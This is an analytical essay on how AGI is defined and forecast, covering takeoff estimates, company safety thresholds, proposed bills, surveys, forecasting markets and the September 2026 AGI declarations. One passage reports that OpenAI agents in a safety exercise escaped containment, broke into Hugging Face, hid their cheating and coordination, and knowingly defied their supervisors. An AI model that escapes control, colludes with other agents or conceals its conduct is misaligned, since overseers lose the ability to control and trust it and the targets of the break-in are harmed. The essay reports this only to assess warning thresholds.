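In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. This affects estimates of how much time people will have, because the time between two thresholds depends on which kind of work they refer to. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave these probabilities:

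| Time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks | Cognitive tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The transition is likely to take longer when measured by AI research rather than by all cognitive work, because the measurement starts earlier. Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 20% of AI research by the time it can readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, which would already be speeding up progress. A government that monitored AI research would therefore probably have more time to prepare than one that monitored the wider economy.

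Some evidence suggests that this acceleration has begun. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Official growth figures for 2025 had shown no such acceleration. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not show that AI can choose research questions or judge which results matter.

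A threshold for AI research can be stated as a capability, such as doing a researcher's job, or as an impact, such as doubling the pace of progress. The capability version resembles the definition in OpenAI's charter but applies to a single occupation instead of most of the economy. For risk assessment, the choice of which work to measure may therefore matter more than the choice between capability and impact.

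### Fast learners and skilled systems

Learning efficiency affects how long a safety test's results stay valid. Suppose evaluators test two AI systems before release and find that neither can break into a hospital's computer network. System A would need 50,000 worked examples to learn how, so its developer would probably have to collect the data and train a new version, which evaluators could test. System B can learn from twenty examples while in use. If a user supplied them or the system found them online, it could gain the ability a week after passing the test.

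The problem grows if copies pool what they learn, as Patel expects. One copy of System B might learn to attack a network in one office and pass the skill to every other copy. An efficient learner therefore requires monitoring after release, as well as tests of both what it can already do and what it could learn. A high score on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 might be a reason to start that monitoring, although games are an imperfect guide to how quickly a system would learn to do harm.

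A system that learns inefficiently can still be dangerous. If a developer spends a fortune training an AI to find flaws in software, an attack using that skill does just as much harm even if the AI needed millions of examples to learn it. Chollet's objection to treating "bought" skill as evidence of intelligence has no bearing on whether the skill can cause damage.

AI agents can attack a real company before they meet either definition, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. At the time, AI systems still failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index and scored far below the human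 baseline on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The break-in did not cause an irreversible loss of control, but a government waiting for AI to outperform people at most paid work, or to learn as efficiently as people, would have had no reason to prepare for it.

### Triggers in company frameworks and bills

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities require stronger safeguards, and they generally use narrower thresholds than AGI. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its highest threshold for self-improvement would be met if OpenAI had an AI agent that was a superhuman research scientist, or if a model produced a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI labelled the agent a leading indicator and the faster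 progress a lagging one, because the agent's abilities could be tested before they had changed the pace of research. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

METR also based its assessment of Anthropic on capabilities. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. An assessment on these grounds applies only to models with similar capabilities, so evaluators have to repeat it as models improve. If models are now improving twice as fast, each assessment will also go out of date sooner.

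Legislators have begun to propose similar triggers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the development and deployment of "artificial superintelligence". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so, which most researchers would call AGI. The other covers AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is closer to prepotence. Neither definition mentions jobs, profits or growth.

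The bill would also ban AI systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, but does not define it.

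Reason objects that the bill would outlaw existing systems, because the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. This is a strong objection to the wording. "Automate" could mean running one routine experiment or replacing an entire research team, and people could disagree about whether METR's estimated doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But any trigger meant to give warning has to apply to some systems that have not yet caused a catastrophe. It is harder to decide what should happen when a system meets the threshold. Requiring more testing would be reasonable even if many harmless systems met it, but the bill's penalty of up to 20 years in prison calls for a much more precise threshold.

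Another Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would require officials to recommend permanent rules for federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. They would base these on a testing programme's findings on potential weapons uses, self-replication, scheming and other behaviour. As in the company frameworks, the tests would cover specific dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone had established that a system was AGI.

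### Harms that impact definitions track

Impact-based definitions are more useful when the harm is economic. If a government wants to prepare for job losses, the share of paid work that AI can do is close to what it needs to know. A measure of potential impact, such as Davidson's, is especially useful because it can give warning before employers act. Employment figures may change too late, as in the example in *Organizing Intelligence* where all the coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

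Growth is a poor measure of this kind of harm. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and business owners receive 40. AI doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 50 and owners receive 150. Under a growth definition, this would count as a dramatic transformation, but the growth figure would not show that workers had become poorer or that their share of income had fallen from 60% to 25%. To detect growing inequality, a government would need to track wages and ownership of AI systems as well as total output.

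Economic harms could also lead to a loss of control. Critch and Krueger include economic displacement and human "enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. If people gradually handed over most work to AI and lost the skills to take it back, the share of work done by AI would rise for years before the point of no return. Measures of economic impact would then give early warning, which Kokotajlo doubts they can do for a sudden political or military takeover.

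## Which definition matters for forecasting

A forecast of AGI combines a view about technology with a choice of definition, and the choice can move the date by decades. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which Grace and colleagues called the full automation of labour. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work that a human must do, such as jury service.

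| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, according to the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Each respondent gave three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 and 2116 are the years when the average curves reach 50%.

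The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have included physical work only when they thought about occupations. Or they may have ignored the instruction about adoption, in which case part of the gap would be the time they expected adoption to take.

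The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found this gap. The 352 researchers surveyed put full automation 122 years away, but expected that machines could do every task in about 45 years.

Two surveys that use the same definition can also get different dates because they ask the question differently. In 2023, some respondents were asked how likely the "every task" standard was to be reached by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Other respondents were asked by what year the probability would reach certain levels, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

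A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a more exact definition. It required machines, collectively, to do more than 90% of the tasks in the US government's database of occupations better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. This definition specifies the tasks, the comparison group and the year, which the charter's "most economically valuable work" leaves open.

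### What makes a definition forecastable

A forecaster needs a question that somebody can eventually settle. The question should state which result counts, and a named source should publish that result soon after the event. The answer should also depend as little as possible on policy, or the forecaster will have to predict legislation as well as technology.

| Definition | Resolution rule | Source | Delay | Dependence on policy |
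|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most paid work | Vague until someone fixes the tasks, comparison group and pass mark | None named, though a benchmark could serve | Weeks for a test of potential, years for actual replacement | Low for potential, high for replacement |
| $100 billion in profit | Clear for booked profit over a stated period | Company accounts | Months for the accounts, after years of adoption | High |
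| 10% or 30% growth | Clear for recorded growth, unclear for growth under full adoption | Official statistics | Months for the statistics, after years of adoption | High |
| Human-like learning efficiency | Clear for one benchmark with one harness, vague for "any skill" | ARC Prize, for its own games | Days or weeks | Low |

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes the main trade-off. Economic growth is easy to measure but may lag behind AI's abilities, while the share of cognitive tasks AI can do fits economic models but is hard to measure. Davidson also separates AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it, which requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. A forecaster who uses the automation standard also has to predict chip production.

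Efficiency benchmarks do well on all four criteria, but the clear questions they provide may not be the ones people care about. Metaculus' *When will AI pass Chollet's ARC* (2024) asked when an AI would score at least 85% on Chollet's original puzzles. The median forecast was July 2026, but the question resolved on December 20, 2024. Only four people had made forecasts, so their error means little. The question had a definite answer, but it did not settle whether AI could learn other skills as efficiently as people.

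Forecasters can use the work definition if the question names a test. For example, a forecasting site could ask when the Center for AI Safety will first report an agent completing 80% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, with any harness and a budget of $150 per project. This question would leave out some kinds of paid work, but forecasters would know what they were predicting. For most capability forecasts, a fixed test like this is more useful than a profit or growth threshold, which suits forecasts of economic impact better.

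### AGI on forecasting sites

One of the best-known questions on Metaculus dates from 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about a single system that can pass four tests. It must

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- solve Winograd schemas, which require working out what a pronoun refers to
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance exam
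- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that AI had met every requirement except the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the exam, but the question requires one system to do everything. It also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more. Forecasters therefore have to consider whether anyone will build and test a system under these conditions, as well as whether AI has the required abilities.

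A second question concerns the first "general" AI. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must pass a Turing test in which the questioner tries to expose it as an AI, have expert knowledge in various fields, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions.

In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and general AI in November 2030. The three-year gap comes from the definitions, but forecasts under the same definition also move as forecasters change their minds about the technology. Five weeks earlier, the forecast for weakly general AI had been June 2028. The forecast for general AI moved from 2057 in early 2022 to 2031 in early 2023, and was June 2033 in October 2025.

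*Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, raises the possibility that a model could meet every condition of even the stronger question without being able to develop new abilities. Traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%, but the market was very small, so this figure is poor evidence. The objection is still a good one for anyone who wants to forecast AGI in Chollet's sense.

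A vague definition causes more trouble when the person who wrote it leaves. On Manifold, a user called RemNi created *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and a series of similar markets on whether AGI would arrive before various dates and events. RemNi then deleted the account, and moderators had to decide what "AGI" meant. The options included a very demanding Turing test and a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could use in place of a remote employee.

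The moderator who collected the arguments had bet heavily against AGI arriving in the next few years, and expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet. Choosing that standard would have helped those bets, so the moderator leaned towards the Turing test to avoid any suspicion of bias. However, traders who had bet with a remote worker in mind could reasonably have complained.

### AGI by majority vote

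The most carefully worded recent definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. For its survey of April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, judged by 2025 performance
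- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

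The experts' date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. An 80% chance of AGI by 2100, half of it falling before 2050, implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 on the same assumption, or about 60% overall. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the medians of different answers need not come from the same person.)

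The panel is a named source, but it could vote years after a system meets the conditions. If a system met them in 2035 and most panelists were not convinced until 2038, the right answer would be 2038, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and the panel's opinion of it.

The survey also asked experts how AI would rank by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or a 35% chance of at least level 9. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They apparently thought AI could have an impact like that of agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, as Karnofsky expected when he chose the term "transformative AI".

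A narrower question gave useful feedback much sooner, and it didn't require a vote on whether a model was AGI. The panel had to predict the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's tests by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The medians for all three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

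The survey asked the expert panel what share of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario for 2030 as the closest match to the state of AI. The institute first reported the result as the average expert giving that scenario a 23% chance, and corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two numbers can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that 23 out of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" sees almost no chance that a majority will.

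### Forecasts in late 2026

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to a report on Digg. *Organizing Intelligence* defines the term as requiring AI only to match the average person working alone, a much lower standard than outperforming a leading professional in every office job.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which a system would pass by deriving general relativity after being trained only on what people knew in 1911. Almost no human could pass this test, so a system might match people broadly, as his definition requires, years before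 it could pass.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI at least matches the average person | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | September 2027 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI reaches human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system combines a harder Turing test, robotics and expert knowledge | November 2030 |
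| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats leading professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions probably do not explain the whole difference between 2028 and 2050. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI is improving, and recent results support the faster estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to give more weight to Legg's and Hassabis's views on what AI will soon be able to do, but it is weak evidence about when the economy will change.

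Some forecasters predict a milestone more closely tied to the available data than AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had previously estimated its date from METR's task lengths, but nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

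They now prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no improvement, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months, and the milestone corresponds to an uplift of 9. The remainder must then reach 8, which takes four doublings, or two years. Somebody still has to decide what uplift corresponds to the milestone, but companies can measure progress towards it before they reach it.

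Small errors in a growth rate can also produce a wide range of dates. Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. An ability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would arrive in three years at that rate, but in five if growth is only fourfold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *From AGI to ASI* that a median forecast may not be very useful for decisions. They also suggest that AI may bring a series of transformations rather than one large change when AGI arrives, in which case a single date would leave out much of what people want to know.

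### From capability to growth

Turning a forecast of what AI can do into a forecast of economic growth requires further assumptions. Korinek and colleagues make these explicit in a model of the American economy. They multiply the share of tasks AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use AI, then account for how much more productive AI makes the work. The effects on jobs and wages depend partly on how much of the work AI does alone rather than with a worker.

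| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth by 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
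| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14% of tasks and people using it for a tenth of that work. A rough formula for the gain in overall productivity by 2030 is

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, *m* the share of tasks AI can affect, *d* the share of that work done with AI, and *a* the natural logarithm of the productivity multiple on each task. In the extreme scenario *a* is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. The full model gives 13.4%. GDP rises by more than this because firms also invest in more machines and computers.

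In the formula, the gain depends heavily on diffusion. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, *d* would be 0.2 and the gain would be about 5%. Two forecasters could agree exactly about AI's abilities and still differ by a factor of three about its effect on productivity.

The scenarios also fall on different sides of the growth thresholds. If the rest of the world kept pace, growth of 15.4% would exceed Nadella's 10% benchmark but fall short of Cotra's 20–30%. The substantial scenario's 5.4% would slightly exceed the 5% that Nadella mentioned for rich countries.

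Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their model takes AI capability as an assumption, so it can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given level. They also leave out advances in robotics. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the work considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Several reviewers said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

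In another survey, 10,980 American adults answered questions about AI's future abilities and use, and their median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public all expected large advances in AI by 2030, but the median forecast in each group was growth of only 2.5% a year, close to the modest scenario. A person can therefore expect AI to improve rapidly and still forecast no transformation by Nadella's or Cotra's standard.

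Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly capability, diffusion and productivity were rising (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Telling the scenarios apart by GDP may take longer, since almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

### One path, several dates

Suppose five forecasters agree on every number in this invented table. "Practice needed" is how much experience the best AI needs to learn a new job, as a multiple of what a person needs. "Profit" is the leading developer's total profit since year 1.

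| Year | Paid tasks AI can do | Practice needed | Share of those tasks firms give to AI | Total profit | World growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1,000 times | 10% | $10 billion | 3% |
| 2 | 55% | 300 times | 15% | $25 billion | 3% |
| 3 | 70% | 100 times | 25% | $50 billion | 4% |
| 4 | 80% | 30 times | 35% | $90 billion | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 10 times | 50% | $150 billion | 7% |
| 6 | 95% | 3 times | 65% | $230 billion | 10% |
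| 7 | 98% | Same as a person | 80% | $330 billion | 14% |

A forecaster who defines AGI as the *ability* to do most paid work says it arrives in year 2, and one who requires $100 billion in booked profit says year 5. A third, who requires AI to be *doing* most paid work, says year 6. By then AI can do 95% of all tasks and firms give it 65% of those, so it does about 62% of all tasks. A fourth, who requires human-like learning efficiency, says year 7. A fifth requires growth of 30%, which does not occur by the end of the table.

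Suppose a new law delays adoption by three years without slowing the technology. The first and fourth forecasters keep their dates, but the others move theirs later, even though they have learned nothing new about what AI can do.

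## Whether impact definitions keep the goalposts still

A definition makes forecasts comparable only if it still means the same thing when the forecast date arrives. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer makes the common complaint that people change the standard for humanlike intelligence each time AI improves. Impact-based definitions seem to offer a way to stop this.

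One reason to expect impact definitions to keep the goalposts still is that they are harder to train for. A developer can train a model on thousands of puzzles like those in a benchmark, but cannot train it on what millions of customers will want next year. Another reason is that a large enough change would be obvious. Critics could respond to a chess program's victory by saying that it was not really thinking. They could say the same if AI were doing most paid work, but they could not deny that AI was doing the work.

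Both reasons apply only to realised impact. A definition based on potential impact needs a test such as GDPval, and developers can train for it as they can for any other test. Even after a real transformation, people could argue about whether AI caused it.

An economic standard can also be too easy to meet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, objects that under a profit test Apple's iPhones "achieved AGI long ago". He also accuses some researchers of moving the goalposts closer. He said Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig were declaring victory through redefinition when they argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. According to Musser, researchers used to redraw the line between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase it.

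### Four things that can move

Suppose a prize goes to the first robot that can do "most of the work" in a hotel. The organisers list 100 tasks and ask a jury of guests to judge the results. A robot does 60 of them to the jury's satisfaction, so it should win. Any one of four changes would make the same robot fail.

| What changes | New rule | Robot's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | More than half of 100 tasks, with guests as judges | 60%, passes |
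| The threshold | "Most" means at least 80% | 60%, fails |
| The task basket | The organisers drop 40 tasks that the robot now does every day | 20 of 60, or 33%, fails |
| The judge | Hotel managers replace the guests | 48%, fails |
| The reading of the words | "Do" means "do without supervision" | 45%, fails |

A change in how the rule is interpreted is the hardest to notice, because the wording stays the same. Changes can also favour the robot, and some changes are sensible. A hotel that wants to know what it still needs staff for should stop counting the tasks it has automated, but it should not treat the resulting lower score as evidence that the robot has become worse.

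None of the main definitions is fixed in all four respects:

| Definition | Threshold | Task basket | Judge | Reading of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | "Most", with no number | Undated, so it changes with the economy | None named | "Autonomous", "outperform" and "work" are all open |
| $100 billion in profit | Fixed, unless it rose with the investors' caps | None needed | OpenAI's board, later an expert panel | Potential or booked profit, over an unstated period |
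| Faster growth | Proposals from 5% to over 30% | Statisticians keep updating the weights | Statistical offices, for recorded growth only | Whether AI caused the growth |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | A historical comparison | Jobs of 2016, in one of three descriptions | None named | Others use "transformative" for much smaller changes |
| Human-like learning efficiency | As efficient as a person, at any skill | ARC Prize replaces its tests | ARC Prize, for its own tests | Which harness to use, and whether training data counts |

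A definition based on profit doesn't require a basket of tasks, and one based on recorded growth has the most independent judges. The definition in OpenAI's charter leaves all four points open. Davidson's version of it is firmer because it uses a basket of tasks from 2020 and a threshold of 100%, but it still doesn't say who decides whether the threshold has been met. Parties can change even a precise standard by agreement, as Microsoft and OpenAI did.

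### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at a briefing that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). But he left users to decide whether Astra qualified and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

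When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He emphasized Astra's computer use, which is its ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does. Fortune (2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in pieces.

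Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that either the previous model, Astra, or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". By that standard, each person sets their own threshold, so only a survey could show whether he was right.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was more definite, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in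 February. OpenAI's official account had listed benchmark results at the launch without using the term AGI, and on the day of Huang's post its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in developing more capable models.

Huang had already declared AGI in March of that year, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed an impact-based test: an AI that could build and run a billion-dollar technology company. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Intelligibberish's *AI News* (2026), he thought an AI that made a popular app, earned a billion dollars and then shut down would qualify. Fridman had asked for an AI that could *run* a company, so Huang met the standard partly by interpreting it loosely. TechSpot (2026) noted that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time and Astra the second. Astra could not have marked the arrival of AGI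 if AGI already existed in March.

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors paid little attention to the declaration. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, responded on September 10 in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test, the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design.

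ARC Prize had tested Astra's ability to learn new games, and OpenAI had published scores in mathematics, science and computer use, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software. But the society's evidence on the Turing and Lovelace tests came only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

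It also raised the question of which system the claim was about. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The society pointed out that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems achieve together. The charter refers to "systems", which could cover both models, but Huang's declaration was only about Astra.

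### Why the charter did not settle it

OpenAI could have applied the definition in its charter, which Willison found had not changed since at least March 2019. Yet three accounts of the launch gave OpenAI's definition in three different forms. TechRepublic quoted the charter almost exactly. Fortune reported that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as or better than people. This is stricter than the charter about how much work the system must do, but more lenient about how well. The Next Web attributed the phrase "generally smarter than humans" to the charter, though it comes from other OpenAI writing.

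Quoting accurately would not have ended the dispute. OpenAI's launch materials did not include a GDPval score for Astra. The newsletter Tech Trenches says the omission is worth questioning, because GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of the charter's definition. It also accepts that a high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, and that the missing score does not prove that it wasn't.

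Two people could apply the same sentence from the charter and disagree about whether Astra is AGI. One could cite an earlier OpenAI model's success on GDPval as evidence that it is, and the other could cite Astra's many failures on the Remote Labor Index.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian publication Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The threshold can also move when these change. If a government doubled nurses' pay, for example, nursing would become a larger share of valuable work, and an AI that could not nurse would be further from the threshold even though neither the AI nor the charter had changed.

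OpenAI's leaders no longer seemed to want to use the definition of AGI to decide anything. According to Information Age, Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said it was "sort of" here, and denied that declaring it would matter.

### ARC's replacement tests

Efficiency tests have changed more visibly than the charter. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and plans to do so again now that Astra has almost a full score on the third version. Replacing the test would be like changing the basket in the hotel example.

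ARC Prize has a better defense than most people who change a standard. It describes its series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it means to replace each test once AI can pass it. Its definition of AGI is also broader than any one test. And it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, that a full score would not prove AGI.

The foundation also admitted that its researchers had wrongly predicted, before the launch, that AI would keep using many more actions than people even on games it could finish. They found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

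Still, the warning that a full score would not prove AGI doesn't specify what would. If ARC Prize always tests whatever AI cannot yet do, a low score on a new test is weak evidence of how far AI has come, since the designers chose the tasks for their difficulty. Without a stopping rule, the series could continue indefinitely. One possible rule is that AI meets the definition when a determined search finds nothing that ordinary people learn more efficiently than AI does. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, so he evidently expects that such a search would still find something.

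ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement in its next test, which could change the threshold as well as the tasks. Members of the public could complete ARC-AGI-3's games, but few people could improve an AI system or make an original discovery. If the next test includes tasks that only experts can do, an AI's failure would not show that it learns less efficiently than an ordinary person.

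### Patel's case for moving the goalposts

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that some goalpost shifting is justified. If someone had shown him Gemini 3, Google's leading model when he wrote this, in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work, but it could not. Researchers had overcome obstacles he once thought were the last ones, including general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. But AI still could not completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is roughly his definition of AGI. He concluded that intelligence and labour involve more than he had realised.

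His evidence is the revenue that AI companies were not earning. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks firms would pay trillions for AI that could replace them. His reasoning combines two assumptions:

1. AI that passes the old test can do the work.
2. AI that can do the work will soon earn trillions.

If AI passes the test but the trillions do not appear, at least one of these assumptions is false. Patel rejects the first. Kapoor and Narayanan would question the second, because they expect even very capable AI to spread slowly.

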